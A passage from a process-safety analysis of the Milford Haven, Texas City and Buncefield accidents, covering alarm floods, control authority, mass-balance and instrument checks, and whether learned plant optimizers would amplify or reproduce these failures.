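Better alarm settings would have reduced the Toledo flood. Six repeating sources produced just under half of the 765 alarms between 17:30 and 18:45, and a short delay or a wider reset margin can stop such repeats. But without those six, the rate would still have been about 54 alarms per ten minutes. Even if each of the 203 distinct alarms had sounded only once, the rate would have been 27, still in EEMUA's "hard to cope with" range. Deleting the worst repeaters would also have removed the best clue to the source of the naphtha.

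### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of taking over from a machine in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave operators the parts that designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must also watch the automatic system and step in when it cannot handle a situation.

Monitoring a process and taking over from the automation are both hard for someone who rarely controls the process. Manual skill fades without practice, and people cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An operator who takes over also needs to understand the plant's current state, and people build up that understanding by running the plant. Bainbridge noted that process operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the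 plant was doing. At the alarm rate of the Milford Haven flood, almost 400 alarms would have arrived in 15 minutes.

She also argued that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so that operators notice nothing until the controller can no longer compensate. In the one-tank example, suppose a loop holds the level at 2.5 metres by adjusting the outlet, with a steady inflow of 20 cubic metres an hour. The outlet valve can pass 40 cubic metres an hour at first, but clogging reduces that capacity by one cubic metre an hour every hour.

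The level stays constant for 20 hours while the valve opens from 50% to 100%. The level then starts to rise. The alarm at 4.5 metres sounds 6 hours and 20 minutes later, and the tank overflows 45 minutes after that. An alert set at 80% valve opening would have come at hour 15, about 12 hours before the overflow.

Bainbridge's remedy was of this kind. If an automatic system compensates for faults, the plant should also monitor how hard it is working.

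### How a learned optimizer changes the load

A learned optimizer reduces routine work. At Yokkaichi, the model took over as many as 96 valve adjustments in a 12-hour shift (two valves every 15 minutes). Operators could use the time this saves to check readings against each other, as someone needed to do at Texas City.

An optimizer lowers operators' ordinary workload, but their managers decide whether they get the time this frees. Plants can easily base staffing on the ordinary workload. Suppose a company responds by giving each operator two consoles instead of one. The ordinary load per person may be no higher than before, but a power cut that upset both areas would bring each operator twice as many alarms. The optimizer doesn't require this change, and a company could just as well keep its staff.

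Running closer to limits can also raise the alarm count. Suppose a reading varies around its target with a normal distribution, and its alarm is three standard deviations away. The reading is beyond the alarm about 0.13% of the time. If the optimizer moves the target to two standard deviations from the alarm, this rises 17-fold to 2.3%. Cutting the variation by a third would bring it back to 0.13%, and steadier running is one of the main benefits that vendors claim. But steadier running helps much less in a storm or a power cut, because readings start closer to their alarms and a large disturbance sets off more of them at once.

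An optimizer's compensation is also harder to see than a simple loop's. A simple loop works one valve, and an operator can notice that the valve is nearly open. An optimizer can spread the correction over a dozen settings, each of which changes only a little. In the clogging tank, an optimizer that held the level at 4.4 metres to store more liquid would reduce the time between the valve opening fully and the tank overflowing from 7 hours to 3.5. If it could also cut the feed, it might prevent the overflow, but the operators would then see a steady level and a slow loss of production, and they might attribute the loss to something else.

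The optimizer may also add alerts. A system that checks 100 signals every five minutes and wrongly flags one check in a thousand would produce 1.2 false alerts an hour, a modest addition to the 9.5 alarms an hour at Toledo on the day before the fire. During an upset, many signals are unusual, and if the system flagged one check in 20, it would add 10 alerts every ten minutes, enough to reach the flood threshold by itself.

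The most serious effect on operator workload comes when a learned optimizer hands control back. Thresholds for doing so, like those in the cooling plants, are sensible, but an upset that pushes readings past their limits also sets off alarms, so the operator tends to get control back during the alarm flood. If the operator must then choose the settings, that work comes on top of handling the alarms. The Toledo operator who described almost everything as being in manual was in a similar position, though without a learned optimizer.

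A plant can avoid much of this workload by returning control to simple loops with conservative setpoints, or by moving the unit to a state that needs little attention. At Toledo, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought that shutting the unit down or circulating its contents would probably have let the operators cope with the alarms. Deciding who then takes charge is a separate problem.

### Can AI make a flood manageable?

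AI support could help with alarm floods because part of the difficulty is sorting the alarms. At Toledo, software could have grouped the alarms by cause and shown that the gas plant, the fuel gas drum and the open naphtha valve were connected. Fatigue would not affect it after 11 hours, as it might an operator.

The limited figures from operating plants favour software that predicts alarms. Honeywell's pilot trials gave an average of 5 to 10 minutes' notice. At Toledo, that would have moved the warning of a high level in the fuel gas drum from 18:10 to between 18:00 and 18:05, giving the operators perhaps 41 to 46 minutes before the ignition at 18:46, instead of 36.

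Those minutes would have been valuable if the warning had also identified the naphtha valve as the source. A warning about the drum alone might only have led the operators to start draining it earlier. An average lead time also does not show how many predictions were wrong, or whether operators made better decisions with them. To find that out, researchers would have to put operators through the same flood with and without the software, and measure how often and how quickly they found the cause. The trials would need to include wrong advice, because an overloaded operator has little time to check it.

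Bainbridge's argument is weaker when a system can explain what it is doing. It applies more strongly to software that makes good recommendations for months and then fails in an unfamiliar upset, because operators who have had no reason to doubt it are less likely to notice the failure.

### A verdict for each kind of load

Learned plant optimizers reduce operators' workload during routine operation. The accounts from Yokkaichi support this directly, though they do not show what operators did with the time they gained.

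A learned optimizer would amplify the problem of alarm floods if it ran the plant with less margin and gave control back to a person during an upset. This is an inference from Bainbridge's argument, the calculations above and the way existing optimizers switch off, since no learned optimizer was running in any of these accidents. It applies to the operator's workload in each upset. A steadier plant may have fewer upsets and so fewer floods in total, which could outweigh the harm if the remaining floods are survivable. If the optimizer instead handed control back to simple loops and staffing stayed the same, it would only reproduce the problem, because it would leave the alarm settings as they were.

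A learned optimizer reproduces the problem of missing alarms, because it does not repair a jammed switch or restore a disabled gas alarm. If it compensates for a slow fault without reporting how far it has moved its settings, it gives operators even less warning.

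## Who could stop the inflow: control authority

An operator with few alarms and accurate readings may still leave a flow running if the controls for stopping it are elsewhere or if someone else seems to be in charge of it. For hours in each of the three accidents, several people could have stopped the inflow. Hardly any saw a reason to, because they had false information or thought the flow was someone else's responsibility.

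### Milford Haven: nobody had to decide

The control room operators could have cut the feed to the cracking unit or shut the unit down, and the managers on site could have ordered either. No automatic shutdown covered the debutaniser, so they had to make the decision themselves.

The managers who took on hands-on tasks in effect became extra operators, and people made decisions without coordinating them. A discussion about the unit ended at about 11:30 with the unit still running. By then the command to FV-436 had been at 100% for nearly two hours. The pipe broke nearly two hours after the discussion ended.

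When that discussion took place, there was still time to prevent the explosion, and HSE criticized the attempts to keep the unit running. But without a clear rule for when to shut down, the unit would keep running unless somebody took responsibility for the lost production.

### Texas City: a start-up that one meeting had ruled out

Early on 23 March, the refinery's shift directors discussed the start-up. They believed the raffinate storage tanks were full, and the Shift Director later told investigators that the meeting ended with the understanding that the splitter section would not start. According to the CSB, nobody passed this on to the operators. An experienced frontline supervisor, whom the CSB calls Supervisor A, told the crew that the start-up would go ahead. This was consistent with earlier emails, in which the start-up was planned for when the unit that supplied the feed was running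 again. Nobody above the frontline supervisors has acknowledged authorizing the start-up.

Senior managers could have stopped the start-up at that stage. For two years the refinery had carried out a formal safety review before restarting units after major maintenance, and the operations manager and process safety manager had to sign it. The area's safety coordinator did not know the review applied to this unit, so it never took place.

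The shift handover was also incomplete. The operator who filled the tower overnight worked from a satellite control room near the unit. He left about an hour before his shift ended, after briefly telling the night board operator what he had done. The night board operator, who had been running the other two units, then handed over to the day board operator. The log entry read "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with", and the day board operator took it to mean that only the tower contained liquid. Supervisor A arrived more than an hour late and received no handover from the night shift.

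Instructions about where to send the product came by phone and radio, and were rushed and vague. The lead operator thought he had said that the light raffinate tanks were full, so the light product should go to storage with the heavy. The board operator thought he was not supposed to send heavy raffinate to storage, so he closed the outlet valve, which kept the heavy product in the tower. Meanwhile, the outside operators set valves by hand so that the light product would flow into the heavy product's line, which was meant to carry both.

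| Person | Power over the feed | Instructions and duties |
|---|---|---|
| Day board operator | Could stop it from the central control room | Go ahead with the start-up, and send no heavy raffinate to storage |
| Day lead operator | Could act on the unit from the satellite control room | Had a lead role during the maintenance, but no clear duty to lead the start-up |
| Supervisor A | Could order a stop | Went ahead with the start-up, then left at 10:47 |
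| Supervisor B | Could order a stop | Heard that the start-up would not go ahead |
| Shift Director | Could order a stop | Understood that the start-up would not go ahead |

The last three entries in the middle column are inferences from these people's jobs. The lead operator was also managing contractors, looking for replacement equipment and training two new operators. Two experienced technicians who knew the unit were working on a neighbouring one, where they earned more.

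Supervisor A left for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. Supervisor B was busy with the neighbouring unit and knew little about this one, so the CSB thinks his presence would probably not have helped. BP's own guideline called for experienced staff at every start-up. Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had found in 1996 that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal running.

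But Supervisor A's absence explains only part of the accident. He was still on site when the board operator closed the outlet, and for almost an hour after the feed restarted. At 13:11, three minutes before the overflow, he spoke with the lead operator and suggested opening a bypass valve to relieve the pressure. This would have made sense if the tower had held only eight feet of liquid, but it was nearly full.

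### Buncefield: a flow set from elsewhere

The supervisors at Buncefield could choose which tank received a UKOP delivery, but controllers at other sites set how fast it arrived. Apart from the tank gauges, the depot had nothing to show even whether a UKOP line was running. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, there were only three ways to stop one of these lines in an emergency:

- a telephone call to another terminal;
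- the high-level switch on a tank;
- a manual call point on the neighbouring British Pipeline Agency site.

The gauging screen also had a red "stop" button, which should have closed the valves on all the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know this. Only the Finaline had a working emergency stop in the control room.

Central control makes sense for a pipeline that supplies several depots, because a change at one depot affects the flow to the others. But each depot then needs to know its own flow and have a reliable way to refuse it. At Buncefield, staff also understood that the UKOP lines had priority over the Finaline, because slowing or stopping them might lead to a financial penalty for the site. A supervisor with doubts about a tank therefore had a reason not to ask for either.

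The supervisors did not know about the jump in flow shortly before the explosion. Tank 912 was already overflowing, so the increase enlarged the spill but did not cause it. If the flow had increased at the start of the delivery, the tank would have reached its high alarm level in five and a half hours instead of nine, and any filling time the supervisors had worked out would have been wrong.

By 05:59, when a supervisor correctly identified the tank, a better means of stopping the flow would probably not have helped. The explosion was about two minutes away, and even a connected stop button might have needed several minutes to close the valves. In the three hours before, the supervisors could have moved the delivery and the pipeline controllers could have stopped it. But the supervisors had confused the pipelines, and the pipeline controllers seem to have had no sign that the tank was full,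 since they raised the flow.

### Four patterns

The failures of authority fall into four patterns, though one failure can belong to more than one.

| Pattern | Milford Haven | Texas City | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers for one flow | Managers and operators made separate decisions about one unit | The board operator closed the outlet while others set valves to use its line | Pipeline controllers set the rate and supervisors chose the tank |
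| No controller for a flow | Nobody had the clear duty to shut the unit down | Nobody took over Supervisor A's role after 10:47 | Nobody was tracking the UKOP delivery as it filled Tank 912 |
| A controller without feedback | Operators had no true reading of the column's level or outflow | The board operator had no true level reading | Supervisors had no UKOP flow reading |
| A duty moved from machine to person without instruction | After the 1991 pump-out change, removing liquid faster from the flare drum depended on a person | With the outlet valve in manual, the board operator had to do the level loop's job | With the stop button unconnected, stopping a UKOP line depended on a telephone call |

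When two parties share control of an inflow, it can easily happen that neither exercises it. At Buncefield, each side could assume that the other was watching the delivery. At Texas City, five people could have stopped the feed or ordered a stop.

The transfer of duty from machine to operator was least visible at Texas City. Operators who ran the valve by hand instead of leaving it to the level loop had to keep comparing level, inflow and outflow. The start-up procedure did not tell them how to do this or explain why sending liquid to storage mattered for safety.

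### An operator's cut that does not hold

Suppose that four controllers can affect the feed to a tank. A flow loop moves the inlet valve, an operator and a learned optimizer can both change the loop's setpoint, and the vendor can change the optimizer's limits from its own offices. The loop follows the operator's setpoint in local mode and the optimizer's in remote mode. Many systems make the operator switch to local mode before entering a setpoint. This one accepts an entry in remote mode without switching to local, and its display does not make the mode obvious.

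This example uses the same five-metre tank as the earlier ones, with the same draw of 20 cubic metres an hour. Its level reading has frozen at 3 metres. The optimizer can set the feed between 15 and 25 cubic metres an hour and tries to store as much as it can below a 4-metre limit.

An operator outside reads the sight glass and reports that the true level is 4 metres. The control room operator cuts the feed to 10, which should lower the level by a metre an hour. Five minutes later the optimizer runs again and sets the feed to 25, because the frozen reading is a metre below the limit.

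| Minutes after the cut | Feed, m³/h | Level the operator expects | Reading | True level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.00 m | 3.00 m | 4.00 m |
| 5 | 25 | 3.92 m | 3.00 m | 3.92 m |
| 30 | 25 | 3.50 m | 3.00 m | 4.13 m |
| 60 | 25 | 3.00 m | 3.00 m | 4.38 m |

After an hour, the level the operator expects exactly matches the frozen reading, so the operator may well conclude that the transmitter is working again. The feed rate on the screen shows that the cut did not hold, but the operator may not check it. At Milford Haven, the operators' screens also showed that the splitter was empty.

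Even with a correct level reading, the optimizer would have raised the feed from the operator's 10 to at least 15, the lowest it permits. Engineers choose such a range to prevent extreme settings in normal operation, but it also excludes the very low feed that an operator needs in an emergency.

The vendor can make the situation worse without writing a setpoint. If it had raised the upper limit from 25 to 30 the night before, the tank would overflow 70 minutes after the operator's cut instead of 2 hours and 15 minutes after it. An operator who did not know about the new limit would be in a similar position to the Buncefield supervisors when the pipeline flow jumped.

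### When the optimizer drops out

Suppose that the optimizer loses a signal it needs and drops out 60 minutes after the cut, with the true level at 4.38 metres. What happens next depends on a choice that engineers made when they installed it:

- If the loop keeps the last setpoint, 25, the tank overflows 75 minutes later.
- If the loop returns to the operator's last entry, 10, the level falls by a metre an hour.
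- If the loop goes to a preset value of 15, the level falls by half a metre an hour.

A working trip at 4.7 metres would stop the flow in the first case, about 40 minutes after the dropout. The alarm at 4.5 metres would not sound, because it uses the frozen reading.

Keeping the last setpoint is the smoothest choice for the process but, in this example, the most dangerous. It also gives the operator the least sign that anything has changed. If the operator thinks the optimizer is still running and the draw then stops, nobody adjusts the feed, and the tank overflows in 15 minutes. Even a running optimizer with a correct reading could only have cut the feed to 15, which would fill the remaining space in 25 minutes, so an optimizer with a minimum feed above zero cannot replace a trip.

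One remedy would be to give the operator's entry priority until the operator deliberately hands control back. That would have worked here, but an operator's command can also be the wrong one. At Texas City, the board operator kept the outlet closed, and an automatic controller that overrode him would probably have prevented the accident. A better rule for the feed is to take the lower of the two setpoints:

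feed = min(operator's setpoint, optimizer's setpoint)

Either controller can then reduce the inflow, and neither can undo the other's cut. The scheme with two level controllers uses the same kind of selector. In the example, this selector would have held the feed at 10, whatever mode the operator believed was active. It suits a tank, where reducing the inflow is the safe action. At Texas City, a loss of liquid could damage the furnace, so engineers would also need a safeguard against a low level.

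### A verdict for each pattern

A learned optimizer would amplify the problem of having two controllers for one flow, because it adds another controller that can rewrite the setpoint every few minutes without information about why an operator changed it. A conventional optimizer would do the same, so the arrangement matters more than the learning. But an operator may find it harder to work out why a learned optimizer reversed a cut in the flow. With the selector in place, a learned optimizer would reproduce the problem rather than amplify it.

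If a flow has no controller, adding a learned optimizer reproduces that flaw. An optimizer that controlled the feed and had a true level reading could reduce the flaw, because software does not leave early or for a family emergency. However, the feed is not one of the two things the Big West optimizer adjusts, and operators who expect the software to cope may watch the flow less closely.

An optimizer can also lack feedback it needs, because it receives only the signals that engineers connect to it. Installing one could be an opportunity to add missing signals like the UKOP flow data, which existed but which the depot could not access. A remote vendor would have less feedback than the people on site, since it would not hear an outside operator's radio report unless someone passed it on.

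The verdict is "amplify" for duties that pass from machine to person without instruction. This happened once at Milford Haven, in 1991, but an optimizer's duties can return to the operator whenever it drops out, often when the operator is busiest. Existing systems limit the danger by returning to ordinary control. If a plant set safe fallback values and trained operators to check them, the verdict could return to "reproduce". All four verdicts are inferences from the accidents and the hypothetical tank.

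### Whether US rules cover a change of controller

The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety management standard requires plants that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals to review changes in process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures before making them. This review is called management of change. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) states that the requirement does not cover organizational, personnel or policy changes.

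The rule would therefore probably cover installing a learned optimizer, as a change in technology or equipment, and setting a new feed limit, if that limit is part of an operating procedure. It is much less likely to cover giving one operator two consoles or setting a new target for how many hours the optimizer stays on. Neither alters any equipment, but the first changes who is available to act and the second could discourage operators from switching the optimizer off. Moving supervision of the optimizer from a plant engineer to a remote vendor is a borderline case, because the new connection might need a review even if the change in responsibility did not. This is an interpretation, and OSHA may read the rule differently.

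After Texas City, the CSB recommended that OSHA require a review of organizational changes that may affect process safety. Its examples were mergers and reorganizations, changes in staffing levels or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. The wording would cover the operator with two consoles. It does not mention control authority, so a plant could argue that the requirement doesn't cover a change in who may override an optimizer if staffing and budget stay the same.

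This was the only one of the investigation's 26 recommendations still open in March 2025. Its status was "Open – Unacceptable Response", and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board was still urging OSHA to include the change in its next revision of the standard. A later revision could change this, so plant owners need to check the current text.

A broader rule alone would not be enough. The CSB found that the Texas City refinery's policy already required reviews of changes in personnel, staffing and organization, but the refinery generally did not review organizational changes. A review completed in 2001 concluded that start-ups of the unit would need extra supervisory help, but managers did not provide it on 23 March 2005.

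The case for a federal rule is that inspectors could enforce it, whereas a company can ignore its own policy. Voluntary practice was also inconsistent. The CSB cites a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical processing companies included organizational change in their reviews. The CSB claims only that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had assessed the safety effects of such changes.

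## Checks against false readings, tried on the three accidents

People with the authority to stop a flow also need a reason to stop it. In all three control rooms, false readings hid that reason, although other readings contradicted the false ones. Several kinds of check could have exposed the contradiction. A mass balance is probably the cheapest, because it mostly uses instruments a plant already has.

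### The balance as an alarm

Over a fixed period, say the last half hour, a computer adds up the volume that meters recorded entering a vessel, *V_in*, and leaving it, *V_out*. It then takes the change in the level reading, *Δh*, multiplies it by the vessel's floor area *A*, and works out the volume that the readings leave unexplained:

R = V_in − V_out − A · Δh

With perfect instruments and no unmetered flows, *R* would be zero. Real instruments have errors, so the alarm needs a threshold:

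M = e_in · V_in + e_out · V_out + 2 · A · e_h

Here *e_in* and *e_out* are the errors of the flow meters as fractions of the flow, and *e_h* is the error of the level reading, which counts twice because measuring a change in level takes two readings. The alarm sounds when *R* is above *M* or below −*M*. Since *M* adds up the worst errors, the alarm does not sound as long as every instrument is within its stated error. The cases below assume a 5% error for every flow meter, a round figure that simplifies the arithmetic and does not come from the investigations.

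### Three worked cases

At Buncefield about 550 cubic metres an hour entered Tank 912, or 275 every half hour. The tank's floor area was about 500 square metres. If the gauge was accurate to a centimetre, the threshold is 24 cubic metres. After the gauge stuck at 03:05, the unexplained volume grew by about 9 cubic metres a minute, so it would have passed the threshold and triggered the alarm in under three minutes. That was more than two hours before the tank began to overflow at 05:20. By then about 1,240 cubic metres had entered the tank while the reading stayed the same.

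At Texas City, about 66 cubic metres of feed entered every half hour, and the faulty outflow meter showed 14 leaving. The level reading was falling slightly, so about 53 cubic metres were unexplained, compared with a threshold of about 5.

A start-up needs a looser threshold, because liquid also fills the furnace tubes, heat exchangers and pipes. The night crew had already filled these, but the day board operator did not know it. If engineers had allowed 40 cubic metres for this and the count had started at 10:10, when the feed was running at its full rate, the alarm would have sounded at about 10:35. The liquid was then no higher than about 40 feet in the 170-foot tower, which did not overflow until more than two and a half hours later.

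At Milford Haven the feed to the recovery section stayed above 230 cubic metres an hour while the naphtha splitter read empty. Some of the feed left as gas or butane, but even if only a fifth of the total was naphtha bound for the splitter, 23 cubic metres should have arrived every half hour, and none did. By about 09:40 the flow meter at FV-436 showed liquid passing, so a balance around the splitter would have raised an alarm by about 10:10, more than three hours before the pipe broke.

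These are estimates of when an alarm could have sounded, not of whether anyone would have acted on it. That is especially uncertain at Milford Haven, where it would have been one more alarm among hundreds. In the other two control rooms, there would have been few other alarms to distract from it.

### Where the balance fails

At Milford Haven, the result of a mass balance depends on where engineers draw the boundary. A balance around the debutaniser alone could have come out close to zero while the column filled, because the false flow reading agreed with the frozen level reading. If the outflow meter at Texas City had stuck at 20,000 barrels a day, the balance there would have failed in the same way.

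The remedy is to use every flow meter in two balances, as the outflow of one vessel and the inflow of the next. A false flow reading can then hide a frozen level reading in one balance, but it will cause a mismatch in the other. The mismatch doesn't identify the faulty instrument. An empty splitter and one whose level gauge has failed at zero look alike at first, and operators would have to check whether any product was leaving the splitter to tell them apart.

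The balance also needs an inflow figure. Until the mid-1990s one team ran both the Buncefield depot and the pipeline facilities next to it, and could see what the pipelines were delivering. After the operations separated, HOSL's staff learned about UKOP deliveries by telephone, fax and email, and there is no evidence that anyone formally reviewed what information the staff had lost.

Even a flow estimate that could be wrong by half would have been enough. If the supervisors had entered one, the threshold would have risen to about 148 cubic metres, and the alarm would have sounded about 16 minutes after the gauge stuck. The movement check, which nobody used, didn't need a flow figure.

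Slow errors can also stay below the threshold. Over the nine hours it took to fill Tank 912 to its high alarm, a 5% meter error amounts to about 250 cubic metres, or half a metre of level, so the check would have missed a gauge that drifted by less than that. The overflow point was about two metres above the high alarm, so this weakness matters much less than the ability to catch a gauge that has stopped.

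### What the balance costs

Suppose engineers set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations of normal measurement error, instead of adding up the worst errors, and the computer checks 100 vessels every half hour. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the system will give about 13 false alarms a day. At five standard deviations, it will give about one a year. At Buncefield, raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations would have delayed the alarm by less than two minutes. The discrepancies in the three accidents were close to the whole inflow, so a more sensitive threshold would have helped little.

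False alarms from random error are therefore easy to avoid. Alarms from instruments in poor repair are harder to avoid because they indicate real faults. In a plant as poorly maintained as Milford Haven, a balance alarm might be on for half the vessels at any time, and operators would learn to ignore it. The main burden of using the check is the maintenance needed to prevent these alarms.

Calculating the material balance by hand also takes operators' time. The CSB reports a BP assessment that running the board operator's three units in steady conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and a start-up added to that work. The CSB still treats the balance as something operators should calculate whenever flows may not match or a level is uncertain, and it quotes industry guidance that written procedures should include any calculation an operator needs. A computer can do the calculation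 every few minutes without taking anyone's time.

### Valve position sensors

A sensor on the valve stem would have been the most direct check at Milford Haven. It would have shown FV-436 shut while the command rose to 100%, so an alarm on the difference between position and command could have sounded before 09:40. Such an alarm has to allow for the time a valve takes to move, or every large adjustment will set it off. A stem sensor can also give a misleading reading if the part that blocks the flow has come loose from the stem.

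A valve position sensor would not have helped at Texas City or Buncefield, where the valves that mattered were where the operators had put them. A different valve did stick at Texas City. On 26 February and again on 22 March, operators tried to move the valve that vented gas from the tower during start-ups, and colleagues outside saw that it did not move, which is what a sensor would have shown. They told a supervisor, but nobody wrote a repair order, and the same supervisor signed the start-up procedure to say that all the control valves worked. On 23 March operators had to vent the tower through a hand-operated valve instead.

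### Two unlike level instruments

Henry Kister, a specialist in distillation towers whom the CSB cites, reviewed 900 cases of tower trouble. More problems began at the base of the tower than anywhere else, and half of those involved a high liquid level. He names faulty level measurement and control as the main causes of high levels, and he advises against continuing a start-up without a reliable level reading.

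A second instrument helps most if it works on a different principle. A second displacer at the same height in the Texas City tower would also have lost buoyancy as the liquid warmed, and the two false readings would have fallen together. The reading from an instrument that measures the pressure difference between the bottom and top of the tower would have risen instead. The pressure at the bottom alone would have been misleading, because the gas trapped above the liquid was also being compressed. An alarm set to sound when the two instruments differed by 10 feet of liquid would have gone off at about 10:00, some ten minutes after the feed restarted.

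At Buncefield, Tank 912 already had two different devices, a gauge and a switch, but they could not be compared during an ordinary fill because the switch gave no reading until the liquid reached it. A second gauge could have been compared with the first continuously. With an alarm set to sound when the two differed by five centimetres, a second gauge would have exposed the stuck one in about three minutes, and would probably have exposed the problem earlier, in the autumn, when the first gauge was sticking every week.

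Extra instruments also need repair. Every device that could have shown the level in the Texas City tower was faulty on the day of the accident, including a separate low-level switch that played no part in it. When a tower at Whiting overfilled nine months later, liquid got into the fuel gas and flames shot out of two furnaces. BP's investigators recommended adding another level indicator and repairing the tower's two broken pressure indicators.

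### Frozen and saturated readings

Software can also check whether a single reading has stopped responding. At Buncefield, a few minutes without a change would have been enough to show this. But an idle tank also gives a constant reading, sometimes for days, so to avoid false alarms the check has to run only when liquid is moving.

The debutaniser's frozen 79% is a harder case, since a good control loop also holds a level nearly constant. The storm would have helped distinguish the two, because a true level would hardly have stayed at one number for hours while the feed was lost and regained and the compressor tripped.

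Saturation is easier to detect, since the reading is at the end of the instrument's range. At Milford Haven the display could have marked the flare drum's level as unknown once the indicator reached its limit, instead of showing a figure that looked like a measurement.

At Texas City a saturation alarm would have made matters worse. An alarm set at 95% would have come on during the night, when the reading reached 99%, and stayed on in the morning at 97%. By 11:16 the reading was 93%, so the alarm would have cleared while the tower held 67 feet of liquid. The board operator already thought the level was coming down, and the cleared alarm would have seemed to confirm it. A better design keeps the alarm on until a different instrument shows that the liquid is back within range, but it would have interrupted most of the recorded start-ups, or operators would have learned to override it.

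### Independent trips and their tests

All the checks above depend on a person acting. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, ranks safeguards by reliability, and the CSB reproduces its ranking. Passive measures, such as keeping a smaller amount of flammable liquid on site, come highest, followed by active ones such as emergency shutdown systems. Procedures come last because they rely on people acting correctly and in time, and a balance display belongs in this group.

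A trip can be set well above the range in which operators normally work. At Texas City, a trip that cut the feed at 30 feet would have acted at about 10:20, with 140 feet of tower still empty. It would not have interrupted the start-ups that went only slightly above the transmitter's range, though the records don't show how many there were.

An override that reduces the feed as the level rises, and eventually stops it, loses less production than a trip. The Instrument Society of America published this suggestion for columns in 1985. The override needs an accurate level reading, however, so one that used the Texas City transmitter would have been useless.

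False trips are the main drawback. The valve that Tank 912's switch should have closed lay upstream of the branches to two neighbouring terminal users, so a false trip at HOSL would have cut off their fuel as well. On a process unit, a false trip also leads to a restart, and according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, incidents are five times as frequent during start-ups as in normal running.

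Engineers reduce false trips by having several sensors vote. Suppose each sensor has a 5% chance of missing a real high level, gives one false signal every ten years, and fails independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a high level | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | One in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.25% | One in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 9.75% | Very rare |
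| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.7% | Very rare |

Three sensors come close to the best value in both columns. This assumes that the sensors fail independently, but sensors that share a maintenance crew, a supplier or a misunderstood padlock can fail together.

A trip's faults usually stay hidden until a test or a real emergency. If faults occur at a rate *λ* a year, technicians test every *τ* years, and a test itself leaves the device disabled with probability *q*, the average chance that it is out of action is roughly:

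λτ/2 + q

With one fault every ten years and a monthly test, the first term, the chance that the device has an undetected fault when it is needed, is about 0.4%. If one test in twenty leaves the device disabled, the total is 5.4%, and weekly tests would only reduce it to 5.1%. At Buncefield the problem was *q*, the chance that a test leaves the device disabled, because the padlock was missing.

The tests covered only part of the system. Staff tested the alarms monthly, but the full shutdown only once a year and from a single tank. There is no evidence that anyone tested the new switches when they were fitted at the start of July 2004, and the first satisfactory result on record is from August. Investigators also found that someone had replaced the units linking the switches to the alarm panel with a newer type, which compromised the protection that would have revealed broken or shorted wires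 without a test.

A test can also miss a fault. The test of the drum alarm at Texas City, for example, could not detect a float full of liquid. If half of all faults are of a kind the test cannot detect, a device that averages one fault in ten years will be out of action for about a fifth of its first ten years, however often technicians test it.

### A rule for the optimizer

A simple precaution is a rule, outside the learned model, that stops the optimizer from raising the inflow while readings disagree. Without this rule, the example tank with the submerged displacer overflowed after 4 hours and 54 minutes. With a 5% error in the flow meters and 1% in the transmitter, a balance calculated every half hour raises an alarm after an hour and a half. If the optimizer then holds the feed at 22.5 cubic metres an hour, the tank overflows after a little more than ten hours.

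Holding the feed therefore doubles the time before the spill but doesn't prevent it, because the feed was already larger than the draw. A stronger rule would cut the inflow to slightly less than the metered outflow. With a draw of 20, a feed of 18 would stop the level rising even if both meters were off by 5% in the unfavourable direction.

The stronger rule cuts the feed by 10% for as long as the disagreement lasts. If a false alarm comes once a month and takes two hours to clear, the plant loses about 0.03% of its production. It would lose ten times as much if it stopped the feed completely, and more if the unit then had to restart. If a plant took a week to clear a disagreement, it would lose over 2% of that month's feed.

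The rule can miss the same fault as the balance. If the boundary had been drawn at FV-436, no alarm would have sounded, and the optimizer would have been free to raise the feed. At Buncefield, an optimizer at the depot could not have reduced the flow, because the pipeline controllers set it. The rule must not rely on the learned model to judge which instrument to believe, though a learned fault detector could help technicians decide where to look first.

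### The checks side by side

The table shows roughly how much warning time the checks would have given before the pipe broke at Milford Haven and before the overflow at the other two sites, using the settings assumed above.

| Check | Milford Haven | Texas City | Buncefield | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass balance | 3 h 10 min, if it includes the splitter | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 10 min, with a flow figure | Alarms for every faulty meter |
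| Valve position sensor | Over 3 h 40 min | None | None | A sensor on each important valve |
| Two unlike level instruments | Probably hours | 3 h 10 min | 2 h 10 min | Doubt about which one is wrong |
| Frozen or saturated reading alarm | Probably hours | Cleared too early | 2 h 10 min, if tied to filling | Alarms on quiet vessels |
| Independent trip | Probably hours | 2 h 55 min, if set at 30 feet | 1 h 25 min, had it worked | Restarts after false trips |

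The entries marked "probably hours" are guesses, because it is uncertain when the debutaniser's reading froze and how fast the column filled. Two different types of level instrument would probably have helped in all three accidents. So would the balance, given a well-drawn boundary and a flow figure, though neither check would have closed a valve.

### What the HSE recommended and what standards require

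After Milford Haven, the HSE recommended balance displays and training in balances to help operators see the fault. It also recommended an automatic safety device, such as one that shuts off a tower's feed, to prevent overfilling. For columns where an overfill could be severe, the CSB recommends both redundant instruments and an independent safety system.

A group of regulators, companies and trade unions turned the Buncefield lessons into standards for British fuel depots, the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The standards cover above-ground gasoline tanks with walls more than 5 metres high that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. Tank 912 filled at more than five times that rate. The standards' benchmark is fully automatic overfill protection to safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), a grade defined in BS EN 61511, the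 British edition of the international standard IEC 61511. A SIL 1 function fails in between one in 100 and one in ten of the emergencies it is meant to handle.

Operators of existing sites had six months to compare them with the standards and nine months to agree on an improvement plan with the regulator. The document is guidance, so a site may use other measures, and full compliance may not be reasonably practicable at an older site. It does not set rules for distillation columns.

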